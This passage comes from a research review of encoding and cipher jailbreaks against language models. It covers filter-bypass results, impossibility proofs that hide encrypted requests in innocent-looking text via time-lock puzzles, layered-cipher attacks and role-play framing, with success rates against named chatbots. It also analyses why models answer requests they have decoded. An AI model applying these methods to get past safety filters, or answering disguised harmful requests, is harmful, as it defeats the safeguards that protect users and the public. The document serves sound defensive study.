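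Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* that this gap is itself a weakness. A filter may be unable to decode a text even with unlimited time, which a better filter would fix. Another filter may be able to decode the text but not have enough time, and that problem remains as long as the filter has to be much faster than the model.

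The argument was tested on 2025 versions of four public chatbots, using 12 harmful requests encoded so that decoding them took a lot of work. All 12 succeeded on Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and 11 on Mistral's Le Chat. Known jailbreak texts without the encoding failed every time on Gemini and DeepSeek, so the encoding made the difference there. On Grok and Le Chat, the same texts already worked 92% of the time, so the encoding could add little.

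The researchers could not see the companies' filters, but they inferred that filters were in use because the platforms often rejected the same requests in plain text. Refusal training could also explain some of those rejections. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI resisted the attack. They often began to write harmful text and then removed it, which suggests a check on the output.

Fairoze and colleagues also tested 14 guards with public weights, which let them measure scores and running times directly. They report each guard's average score for an attack and the threshold above which it counts a prompt as malicious, not detection rates. The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models of the same size. DeepSeek-V3, which answered immediately, gave the encoded prompts an average score of 0.05, far below its threshold of 0.85. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, averaged 0.95,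 exactly its threshold. R1 took about 3.5 seconds per prompt, compared with a twentieth of a second for V3. R1 had also received extra training, so the additional time may not explain the whole difference.

One result fits the argument less well. PIGuard, a classifier with 184 million parameters, gave the same encoded prompts an average score of 0.96, against a threshold of about 0.50. It took only six milliseconds, so it is very unlikely to have decoded them and probably reacted to how they looked. On a second kind of encoded prompt, however, its average was only 0.26. A small, fast filter can therefore stop some encoded requests without decoding them if it flags any encoded text, but it would also stop harmless ones.

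### What it costs to block everything encoded

Encoded text is easy to detect. Zychlinski and Kainan measured the average number of characters per token, which drops when a tokenizer processes text unlike ordinary language. On about 120,000 prompts, a simple threshold separated English from five kinds of encoded text with more than 99% accuracy. The measure was unreliable for Chinese and Arabic until the researchers added a second tokenizer. It would presumably miss a private vocabulary, because "paint the chairs" has a normal number of characters per token whatever it stands for.

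The count shows that text is encoded, not that it is harmful. Developers send Base64 when they debug software, students decode ciphers for homework, and puzzle fans do it for pleasure. Suppose a service gets 10 million requests, 1% of them contain encoded text, and 1 in 1,000 of those is harmful. Banning encoded text would block 100,000 requests to stop 100 harmful ones.

Even a better filter can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it catches 90% of the harmful encoded requests and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It then stops 90 harmful requests and blocks 4,995 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 57 alarms is correct. Harmful requests are so rare in this example that even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces most of the alarms.

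Whether it is acceptable to block all encoded text depends on the service. A bank's customer chatbot could refuse all Base64 and hardly anyone would notice, but a coding assistant's users would.

The wording of the request does not always separate the two groups either. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which sets out categories of risk for guards, classifies a Base64 prompt to decode and display a greeting as harmless, and one to decode and execute an encoded order to ignore earlier instructions as risky. But an attacker could just as easily write "display" in front of a harmful message, so a filter has to check what the string contains.

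Users could also get around a ban. Fairoze and colleagues point out that there are unlimited possible encodings, and that a user can present decoding as a word puzzle or a translation exercise without mentioning a code.

Few studies measure how often harmless encoded requests are blocked. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, did so for four small chat models, using look-alike letters. The models refused between 91% and 99% of the harmful requests, but also between 30% and 99% of the harmless ones. Llama 3.1 refused 99% of both, so its refusals no longer depended on whether the request was harmful. The study tested chat models rather than filters, but the same problem affects tests of filters. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* notes that Fairoze and colleagues set their guards' thresholds on ordinary text, so PIGuard's score does not measure how many harmless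 encoded prompts it would block.

### What theory rules out

Two sets of theorems suggest that engineering cannot produce a perfect filter. One set covers filters built without knowledge of the code, and the other covers filters that have too little time to decode the text.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, study filters that judge the meaning of a text. They begin with Rice's theorem: no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print a forbidden sentence. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q silently and then prints the sentence. The new program prints the sentence only if Q finishes, so the checker could be used to find out whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure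 can do this for every program. A prompt can contain a program, including one that decodes hidden text, so no filter can judge every such prompt correctly.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers and prompts, because memory and prompt length are limited. They therefore prove a second result for outputs of at most n tokens. It assumes that the model can transform its answer using any reversible rule the user describes. It also assumes that a disguised text counts as forbidden whenever the original is forbidden and the user knows how to undo the disguise. A filter that cannot determine which rules the user knows must then forbid either every output or none.

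Suppose the filter forbids "Ferns need water" and permits "Tea is ready". Some reversible rule swaps these two sentences and leaves all others unchanged. The user may have told the model to apply that rule, so "Tea is ready" could encode the forbidden sentence, and the filter has to forbid it too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted sentence, so a filter that forbids one sentence has to forbid them all.

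This means a filter can't be certain, but it can still judge what is likely. A user could apply the rule in the proof only if they already knew the forbidden answer, and then they would have no reason to ask for it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would need a general rule such as encryption, and encrypted text normally looks like noise rather than a remark about tea.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit for input filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They assume that innocent prompts are varied, that the filter has to let nearly all of them through, and that the filter runs much faster than the model. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

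The standard puzzle is to compute r^(2^t) mod n, the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. The solver starts with r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after each step. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so the squarings cannot be done in parallel. Whoever made the puzzle knows p and q, and can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

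Take r = 2, t = 1,000 and n = 33, which is 3 × 11. The solver needs 1,000 squarings. The maker divides 2^1000 by 2 × 10 = 20, which leaves 16 and takes about a dozen steps to work out. The answer is then 2^16 mod 33, or 31, after four more squarings. (Anyone can factor 33. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long.)

An attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker hides these bits in a prompt written by a language model, which normally chooses each word partly at random, by using them in place of the random numbers. If "plants" and "flowers" are equally likely to come next, a 0 can select one and a 1 the other. The result reads like any other innocent prompt.

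Ball and colleagues then construct a model that recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. If a fast filter could tell these prompts from innocent ones, it could also tell the puzzle's bits from random ones without solving the puzzle, which the proof assumes no fast filter can do. So for any varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones.

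### Stronger filters, and filters that read the answer

The model in this proof has the decoding procedure built in, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that it is contrived. Fairoze and colleagues used ordinary chatbots and simple encodings, which come with no mathematical guarantee. A short program can try all 25 shift ciphers in far less time than a language model needs to write a sentence, so a filter that decodes text before judging it (a defence covered in a later section) could close part of the gap with little computation. The attack by Fairoze and colleagues shows that the filters of 2025 did not do enough decoding, but it does not prove that fast filters never can.

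The theorem also doesn't apply when the filter has as much time as the model, because the filter can then solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues argue that such a filter would be pointless, since an operator who trusted it could use it in place of the model, and one who didn't would have to make the filter safe. Their argument is strongest when the model is untrustworthy. An operator whose model usually behaves well but is sometimes fooled may still gain from a second check of equal ability, as o3's results suggest, but would have to weigh that gain against the cost of the check and its false alarms.

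Ball and colleagues also prove theorems that hold even against filters more powerful than the model. In these theorems, the model holds a secret key, and the attacker either shares that key or uses the matching public key. The jailbreaks described so far use no secret key, because the prompt contains the decoding instruction.

A filter that also checks the answer has a second chance to catch harmful content. Ball and colleagues prove a limit on output filters too, including those that run for longer than the model. But their proof assumes a malicious model and a kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can recognise, such as a business plan with hidden bad effects. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harmful outputs are easy to recognise. If the user asks for an encoded answer, the result of Glukhov and colleagues is relevant only to a filter that lacks the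 encoding rule. An exchange classifier receives the prompt as well as the answer, so if the prompt states the rule, the classifier again has all the information and needs only enough computing power to use it.

Xin and colleagues measured how much more a filter catches when it checks the model's replies instead of the prompts. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 10% of the CodeChameleon prompts sent to GPT-4o and 59% of the replies. A judging model classified 71% of the replies as harmful, so even when checking replies, the filter missed at least one in six harmful ones.

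## Why models answer some requests they have decoded

Once a model has decoded a hidden request, only its own refusal can stop it from starting to answer. Models often do refuse. In tests by Handa and colleagues, GPT-4o could read over 90% of the requests whether they were encoded in Base64 or in the most successful pair of stacked ciphers, but it gave unsafe replies far more often to the stacked ones, so its refusals depended on more than whether it could read the request.

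### What a second layer changed

Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Three Minds, One Legend*, built an attack called SEAL that stacks up to six ciphers, such as letter substitutions, number codes and ways of reversing text. They measured how often reasoning models recovered the request and how often the models answered it. Each prompt placed the ciphertext in a fictional story, gave decoding steps for every layer and asked for a detailed result. A judging model scored the replies, and the researchers read every reply it marked unsafe.

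The first tests used a single layer of encryption, with 1,583 harmful requests sent to OpenAI's o4-mini under each of nine ciphers. For eight of the ciphers, o4-mini recovered at least 97.9% of the requests but gave harmful answers to only 16% to 27%. For the ninth, the Vigenère cipher, which uses a keyword, it recovered 45% and gave harmful answers to 15%.

The main tests used 125 of these requests. The table shows the results, as percentages, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two prompt layouts, one with the ciphertext inside the story and one with it in its own marked section.

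| Layers | Recovered, inside story | Harmful answers, inside story | Recovered, set apart | Harmful answers, set apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0 | 1.6 | 99.2 | 19.8 |
| 2 | 99.4 | 53.6 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| 3 | 91.6 | 65.6 | 92.4 | 69.2 |

When the ciphertext was inside the story, adding a second layer barely changed how often Claude recovered the request, but it raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.6% to 53.6%. Better decoding cannot explain a rise that large, so Claude must have become less likely to refuse requests it had recovered.

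Attack success eventually falls as layers are added because a model can't answer a request it has failed to decode. The attack success rate is roughly the share of requests the model decodes multiplied by the share of those it answers. If every harmful answer followed a correct decoding, Claude answered about 2% of the requests it decoded at one layer, 54% at two and 72% at three. But by six layers it decoded only about half. Even if it answered 80% of those (a hypothetical figure), the success rate would fall to about 40%.

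Results with Claude's optional thinking mode, in which it works at length before answering, fit this account. Jailbreaks succeeded most often at three layers with thinking on and at two with it off. With two or more layers, they succeeded more often with thinking on, probably because thinking helped Claude keep decoding as the number of layers grew.

The fall appears when the ciphers are chosen at random. Nguyen and colleagues also report an attack success rate of 85.6% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a version of SEAL that adjusts its choice of ciphers after each failure. That version records the smallest number of layers that worked for each request, so its total number of successes cannot fall as the limit on layers rises.

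### How much of the rise comes from the design

The jump from one layer to two is harder to trust partly because Nguyen and colleagues picked the 125 requests, out of 296, that o4-mini had not answered under any single cipher. This selection lowers the one-layer figure. Some of these requests would probably be answered on a second attempt without an added layer, just as some students who fail a test would pass a retake without learning anything new.

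A rough estimate from the published rates is that about 177 of the 1,583 requests would have failed under all nine ciphers by chance if success under one cipher were unrelated to success under another. In fact 296 failed, so chance may account for many of them. A comparison attack that only reversed words succeeded against o4-mini on 16% of the 125 requests, even though the selection had already covered reversed words. Random stacks of ciphers reached 68.8% on the same model, so the selection probably explains a modest part of the difference. The selection should affect the Claude results even less, because it depended on a different model's refusals.

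The prompts included the story regardless of the number of cipher layers, so the story cannot by itself explain why success rose with the second layer. However, moving the ciphertext out of the story raised one-layer success on Claude from 1.6% to 19.8%. A second layer then added 44 percentage points instead of 52, which is still a large gain.

The effect of repeated attempts is harder to assess because SEAL can try several ciphers on a request at each depth, and Nguyen and colleagues don't give the number they used. If each request got three independent attempts, a success rate of 23% per attempt would break 54% of requests. Repeated attempts might also help more with two layers, because eight ciphers give eight single-layer prompts but 56 ordered pairs. No one of these features could easily turn 1.6% into 53.6%, so the direction of the change seems reliable, but its size is uncertain.

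### Five possible reasons

Suppose again that a chatbot is not allowed to discuss plants, and that it correctly decodes a request to explain how to water them. It could still answer for at least five reasons. The table lists each reason, what we would expect to see if it is correct, and a comparison that would test it.

| Reason refusal fails | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Developers mostly train refusal on plain text (mismatched generalization) | Refusal returns once the decoded request is written out, even in the model's own working | Answer directly, or write out the decoded text and then answer |
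| The model treats the decoded text as material for a task | Refusal stays weak when a plain request arrives as the solution to a puzzle | Give the same plain sentence as a puzzle's solution and as the user's own message |
| Decoding takes so much effort that the request's harm loses influence | Long harmless work also weakens refusal of a plain request | Have the model decode harmless texts of different lengths, then ask the plain question |
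| The model goes from decoding to answering without a pause | A pause restores refusal, with the wording unchanged | Decode and answer in one go, or stop after decoding and check before answering |
| The framing is persuasive | The same framing works on a plain request | Put the plain request inside the attack's story |

All five reasons could apply to a layered prompt at once. SEAL's prompts changed the number of layers but kept the story, so its results can't separate the effects of the other four. More layers mean more text unlike the training examples, a bigger puzzle, longer work, and more decoding steps leading straight into the answer.

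### Refusal that returns after decoding

Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested what happens when a model decodes a request before answering it. The study used lighter disguises than SEAL, writing Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters and replacing some letters in English with digits. It tested ten open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests in each form.

Bin Safi tested whether a model understood a disguised request by showing it four similar meanings and measuring the probability it gave to each answer letter, which left it no chance to refuse. The small model Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning for 78.5% of the disguised Arabic requests. It refused 5% of the disguised requests, compared with 94% of those in Arabic script.

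Most of the lost refusals did not become harmful answers. The table shows the average percentage of each kind of reply across the ten models.

| Form of the request | Refused | On topic | Off topic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93.2 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Arabic in Latin letters | 25.4 | 5.0 | 64.2 | 5.5 |
| Hindi script | 92.5 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 31.8 | 8.7 | 57.5 | 2.1 |
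| Ordinary English | 98.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| English with digits | 47.8 | 0.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 |

Only 1% of all replies contained specific, usable harmful content. Models often identified a request's meaning when asked for it but wrote about something else when asked to respond. Understanding a request made refusal only a little more likely. The models refused 18% of the requests they had understood and 8% of the others.

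In the decode-first test, five of the models rewrote 50 requests of each kind in the normal script, and Bin Safi sent each model's rewriting back to it as a new request. Refusal rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and disguise. Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate on Hindi rose from 34% to 86%, compared with 100% when the request was in Hindi script from the start. Refusal tended to rise more when the model's rewriting was more accurate.

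So the models still had their refusal training, and a plain version of the request was usually enough to make them refuse. But this procedure puts the request in its normal script, has it come from the user rather than from the model's own working, and adds a break before the answer. Because all three change at once, the result fits the plain-text, task-material and no-pause explanations equally well.

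SEAL gives some reason to doubt that decoding a request into plain text is enough to make a model refuse it. A reasoning model that undoes two or three ciphers probably writes the request out in its working, as GPT-4 had to do with most shift ciphers. If a plain copy anywhere in the working were enough, Claude should have refused most two-layer requests, but it didn't. To separate the explanations, researchers could leave the decoded sentence in the model's working in one condition and send it back as a user message in another, with the same break before the answer in both.

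*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) describes a test of decryption alone, which subtracts a model's score on harmful texts from its score on harmless ones. A large difference would mean that refusal interferes with decryption, while a difference near zero would mean that the model decrypts whatever it gets, as one would expect if it treats the text as material to process. The test would probably show a difference near zero for o4-mini, which recovered harmful requests almost perfectly, but this doesn't explain why the model then refused most of them.

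*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* also gives direct evidence of how far refusal training carries over to disguised text. Zhang and colleagues followed one open model, Tülu 3, through three published stages of training, measuring the percentage of harmful requests it refused minus the percentage of harmless requests it refused. This difference grew from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points with look-alike letters. Training improved the model's judgment by about the same amount in both cases, so disguised text remained about 34 to 35 points behind. This is a weaker form of mismatched generalization than the simplest version of the theory, in which refusal training does not affect encoded text at all.

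### Long working and early decisions

If effort weakens refusal, long reasoning should weaken it even when the request is not encoded. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 harmful requests on s1-32B, an open reasoning model. The model complied with 27% when its reasoning was cut short, 51% when it reasoned normally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged very long reasoning. That last prompt had extra wording, so length may not be the only cause.

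They then looked inside another open model, Qwen3-14B, for what researchers call a refusal direction. A model represents text at each step as a long list of numbers, h. The average list for harmless prompts is subtracted from the average for harmful ones:

v = mean(h, harmful) − mean(h, harmless)

When v is scaled to length one, h · v measures how strongly a prompt activates the signal. This direction influences refusal. When the researchers removed it from the model's activity, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 11% to 91%, and adding it reduced compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

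Zhao and colleagues then put the same harmless puzzle before each request and cut the model's reasoning about it to six lengths, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, the refusal signal weakened for harmful requests but hardly changed for harmless ones. They suggest that the harmful words become a small part of what the model attends to. Layered ciphers could have the same effect, since decoding them produces pages of letters and numbers before the request appears.

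Other results show that the amount of work a request takes does not fully explain why models answer it. An attack based on these long puzzles succeeded against GPT-5-mini in 72% of cases at its minimal effort setting, 76% at low and 68% at high. With only 50 requests per setting, those differences could be chance, but success did not rise steadily with effort. In SEAL, Nguyen and colleagues moved the ciphertext into its own section to make decoding easier, and harmful answers became more common, which is also hard to explain by the amount of work.

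Reasoning can also strengthen refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small reasoning model comply by altering its internal activity. They reversed 39% of its refusals when they kept its original reasoning, 70% when they deleted that reasoning, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under the altered activity. The written reasoning seems to support the model's decision, whether to refuse or to comply, so its content may matter more than its length.

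The decision to answer or refuse can also come very early. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open reasoning models. In those trained on a stronger model's outputs, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could fully determine whether the model refused. The paper did not test encoded prompts, but its finding suggests why models might answer them. The first sentence of the reasoning is likely to be about how to decode the text, so the model may commit to helping before it has decoded the request.

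Attacks that supply the first words of an answer exploit a similar tendency to continue in models that don't reason first. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tried to undo such an attack by adding a harm signal back into the internal activity of two models. This restored refusal more often than a random change of equal size did, by 34 percentage points in one model and 17 in the other. But no setting restored refusal selectively, so knowledge of the harm was at most part of what the models lacked.

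The cleanest test of whether pausing changes how a model responds to encoded requests would keep the decoded text and the conversation identical and vary only whether the model pauses to consider the request before answering. Training models to reason about safety rules, a defence covered in a later section, is meant to build in such a pause.

### Framing that works without encoding

SEAL's story may be much of the reason the models answered. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) left harmful requests unencoded and surrounded them with a role, a scenario and instructions about the answer. Four open models refused between 41% and 99% of the plain requests, but between 0% and 10% of the framed ones. For most of the models, the framed version also omitted the standard system message, which may have contributed to the lower refusal rates.

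The parts of the framing reinforced one another. Adding the scenario to a prompt that already had the answer instructions raised harmful compliance by 38 percentage points on average. Adding the instructions to a prompt that already had the scenario raised it by 54. Adding the role to both raised it by another 12. SEAL's prompts also have a scenario and answer instructions, the pair that accounted for most of the increase.

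Still, Claude answered only 1.6% of requests when SEAL's framing surrounded a single cipher. Either the framing had little effect on Claude or it needed something that came with the second layer. The parts of a role-play prompt can depend on each other in this way, so a story and a second cipher might too. Testing a plain request inside the same story would measure the story's effect alone, and testing a stacked cipher without the story would measure the ciphers' effect. CipherChat's SelfCipher used no encoding, so its results show how much the surrounding words can achieve.

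*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* includes a control of the first kind. Besides plain requests and requests in look-alike letters, Zhang and colleagues sent plain requests inside the attack's template, which tells the model to expect an encoding. The table shows the refusal rates for two of the models.

| Model and type of request | Plain | Plain, in template | Look-alike letters, in template |
|---|---|---|---|
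| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | 93 | 99 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | 10 | 83 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmful | 93 | 92 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmless | 11 | 12 | 33 |

Llama refused almost everything once the template mentioned an encoding, even when the request itself was unencoded. For Qwen, the template had no clear effect, but changing the letters did. Without the middle column, both changes would look like effects of the encoding. Framing can evidently make a model more likely to refuse as well as more likely to comply, so measuring what SEAL's story contributed requires testing it separately.

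### Signs of harm inside the model

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request because it does not detect the harm, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found different internal signals for harmfulness and refusal. At the last word of the user's instruction, a model's internal activity grouped requests by whether they were harmful, and at the last token before the answer, by whether the model was about to refuse. Harmful requests that the model accepted were grouped with other harmful requests at the first position and with other accepted requests at the second.

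To check that these signals represented different things, the researchers asked the models whether a prompt could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness signal made a model answer yes for a harmless prompt. Strengthening the refusal signal made it refuse ordinary requests, but it generally still answered no when asked whether they could cause harm. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. None of the jailbreaks in this work used ciphers.

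Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar split for role-play, with a clear sign of harm in the model's internal activity at the request but little of it at the start of the answer. They took the difference in activity between matched harmful and harmless requests, and compared its strength with and without the role-play framing. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as for plain requests, and 0 means it has gone. When role-play overturned a refusal, three of the models scored between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request but between 0.09 and 0.14 where the answer begins. When the model still refused, the score at the start of the answer was higher, between 0.26 and 0.30.

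Requests hidden in computer code produce a different pattern. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B and found similar patterns in a second model. Role-play prompts activated the harmfulness signal and suppressed the refusal signal, as in the other studies. Prompts that hid the request in code suppressed both signals and looked much like harmless prompts. Once the model began to answer, some sign of harm appeared even for the code prompts, though weaker than for the other attacks.

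This fits the idea that a model may work out a disguised request only as it answers, and it is the best internal evidence that models don't pause between decoding and answering. But the signals do not fully determine what a model does, since a third kind of attack, which rewords the request, activated the refusal signal and still got harmful answers. Hiding text in code is also related to layered ciphers but different from them, because the model can often read the words without decoding them letter by letter.

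For real ciphers, the results depend on whether the model can decode them, because its internal activity can show that a request is harmful only after it has recovered the meaning. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that look for harm in that activity, on five letter ciphers. On the ordinary version of Llama 3.1, the probes scored about 60% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. After the model was trained further to decode a cipher, the same probes detected harm in text written in that cipher without being retrained.

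In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), researchers trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests in various ciphers, then trained a probe on the copies' internal activity. The probe caught at least 97% of harmful requests in every cipher, including ciphers absent from its training. This suggests that the models' activity could contain a sign that a request was harmful even when they answered it, in which case the failure would come after recognition.

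However, the tests of the cipher-trained models included no harmless ciphered requests, so a probe that only detected ciphers could have scored just as well. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly, and adding one family of ciphers to its training improved it sharply. These results could mean that the model represents harm somewhat differently in cipher, or that the probe learnt to treat ciphers themselves as the warning sign. Testing the probe on harmless sentences in the same ciphers would distinguish between the two.

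Much of the evidence about models' internals also comes from models too weak to attack with ciphers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) dropped ROT13 from its tests because none of its open models could decode it, and Llama 3.1 8B could not decode Base64 either. Most commercial models that can undo several layers are closed, so outside researchers can't look for the same signals in them.

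Bin Safi's results suggest that the signals might look different in a more capable model. Gemma 2 9B read Arabic in Latin letters only moderately well, and when Bin Safi removed the model's refusal direction for Arabic script, it complied with all 17 of the requests in that form that it had previously refused. It read English with digits much better, but removing the English refusal direction overturned only 12 of 41 refusals. Llama 3.2 3B also read the digits well, and removing the direction overturned almost none of its refusals. When a model reads a disguise fluently, its refusals seem to depend partly on something other than the direction that researchers find with plain text. A weak signal along that direction would then not prove that the model had missed the harm.

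## Measuring bypass, reconstruction and execution separately

Most jailbreak tests report a single number, the share of attempts that produced forbidden content. That number can be low because a filter caught the prompt, the model misread it, or the model understood it and refused. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard such a number can be to interpret. The researchers sent eight open models a set of forbidden requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with eleven known jailbreaks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7% on average, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The judge that scored the answers may also have made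 mistakes, and the overall rate is consistent with all of these explanations.

### Three rates and how they multiply

For each prompt i, let Bᵢ be 1 if the prompt reaches the model and 0 if it does not. Let Rᵢ be 1 if the model recovers the hidden request, and Xᵢ be 1 if the model carries it out. Over N prompts, the three rates are averages:

P(B) = (1/N) ΣBᵢ, P(R) = (1/N) ΣRᵢ, P(X) = (1/N) ΣXᵢ

If each stage requires the one before it, the execution rate is a product:

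P(X) = P(B) × P(R given B) × P(X given R)

The last two factors are conditional rates. To get them, divide each stage's count by the count for the stage before.

Suppose a tester sends 100 encoded questions about plants to a chatbot that isn't allowed to discuss plants. The filter lets 80 through, and the model decodes 60 of those and answers 15. The bypass rate is 80%, the reconstruction rate is 75% (60/80), and the execution rate is 25% (15/60). Multiplying the three gives the overall success rate of 15%. A second chatbot also answers 15 questions, but its filter lets only 20 through and its model decodes 16. This model answers 94% of what it decodes, so almost all of the protection comes from the filter. Anyone who finds an encoding that the filter misses and the model can decode will get nearly every question answered.

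The product rule fails if a model can skip a stage. Handa and colleagues saw unsafe replies to layered requests that the model had not decoded, probably because it guessed the subject from context. A tester can keep the rule valid by counting an execution only when the attempt passed all three stages, and reporting unsafe replies based on guesses separately.

### What the rates show for a layered attack

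Tafreshian measured all three stages for RoguePrompt, which splits a request, applies two classical ciphers and adds instructions for undoing them. The tests ran in April and May 2025 on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 313 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Each model got each request once per method, at default settings.

The five comparison methods included plain Base64, another way of splitting the request, and removing the vowels. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns are conditional rates calculated from the published figures.

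| Method | Bypass | Reconstruction | Execution | Reconstruction given bypass | Execution given reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting and two ciphers | 93.9 | 79.0 | 70.2 | 84 | 89 |
| Base64 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 16.8 | 99.9 | 18 |
| Splitting (comparison method) | 79.6 | 76.4 | 13.0 | 96 | 17 |
| Appeal to authority | 63.7 | 51.5 | 25.1 | 81 | 49 |
| "Pair (concatenation)" | 60.8 | 57.9 | 34.0 | 95 | 59 |
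| Vowels removed | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 100 | 69 |

These percentages are averages over the three models, although the paper's text presents them as results for GPT-4o. There were 939 attempts per method across the models, and the percentages convert exactly into counts. With Base64, 877 prompts got through, and the models decoded 876 and answered 158. With the layered prompts, 882 got through, and the models decoded 742 and answered 659.

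Layering therefore barely helped the attack at the first stage, and it made decoding harder. Its whole advantage over Base64 came at the last stage, where the models answered 89% of the requests they had decoded, compared with 18% for Base64. SEAL reports a similar result, in which adding a second layer barely changed how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered a request but greatly increased its harmful answers.

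Tafreshian also sorted the failures into decoding failures, partial reconstructions, refusals after reconstruction, and others. Of the 280 failed layered attempts, 140 failed during decoding, including 42 partial reconstructions, and 60 were refusals after the model had reconstructed the request. The other 80 evidently include the 57 blocked prompts, because the scheme has no category for them. Of the 781 Base64 failures, 690 were refusals after reconstruction.

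The results by topic suggest that the reconstruction scores miss some requests the models decoded. Among layered prompts that got through, the models recovered 97% of the requests for sexual content but 66% of those about non-violent crimes. A letter cipher works the same way whatever the text is about, and Tafreshian found that the length of the request made little difference. Some of the missing reconstructions were probably silent refusals, in which the model decoded the request but declined without mentioning it. Tafreshian allows for this, suggesting that some models switched to a safe reply after decoding part of the request.

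### Removing one transformation at a time

Tafreshian ran an ablation, removing the splitting and each cipher in turn to find out what each part contributed to the attack. The ciphers appear as A and B in the table.

| Part removed | Bypass | Reconstruction | Execution | Reconstruction given bypass | Execution given reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 79.0 | 70.2 | 84.1 | 88.8 |
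| Splitting | 41.7 | 40.5 | 17.9 | 96.9 | 44.2 |
| Cipher A | 46.9 | 45.6 | 22.6 | 97.3 | 49.5 |
| Cipher B | 45.2 | 43.9 | 21.1 | 97.2 | 48.1 |

These percentages are calculated from the published changes, which the paper's text wrongly describes as percentage points. According to the text, removing the splitting lowered execution by 74.6 percentage points, which is impossible because execution started at 70.2%. A more detailed table in the appendix labels the changes as relative, and treating them as relative gives a whole number of prompts for every model.

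Removing cipher B reduces reconstruction by about 45% because fewer prompts get past the safety filters, so the drop doesn't support Tafreshian's conclusion that cipher B is critical for faithful recovery of the request. Without it, only about half as many prompts got through, but the models decoded 97% of those, compared with 84% for the full attack. The same happened when the splitting or cipher A was missing. The higher decoding rates are what one would expect if each transformation is just one more thing to undo.

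The conditional rates don't prove that, however, because they describe different sets of prompts. The 424 prompts that got through without cipher B may have been easy for the models to decode anyway. A reader could compare the same requests under both conditions if the paper gave results for each prompt, but it gives only totals.

The counts are also oddly uniform. For each of the three models and each missing part, exactly four prompts got through without being reconstructed. If the nine results were independent and each had an expected value of four, the chance of getting four every time would be less than one in a million. The same four requests may have failed each time, or the scoring procedure may have produced the pattern. The paper does not discuss it, and finding the cause would require checking the logs.

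The share of reconstructed requests that the models executed fell by almost half whichever transformation was missing. Each transformation therefore seems to have made the models less likely to refuse a request they had decoded.

### How far to trust the stage labels

A bypass rate should measure how often prompts get past the filter, but Tafreshian inferred it from the replies, and the paper gives two different rules. Its definitions count only a block or an immediate refusal as a failure to bypass. Its description of the scoring program gives a bypass score of 1 for "no refusal", so the 690 refusals after reconstruction would all count as failures too, and Base64's bypass rate would be about 20% instead of 93%. The published figures must therefore use the first rule, which requires someone to tell a refusal by the filter from a refusal by the model, often from a single sentence.

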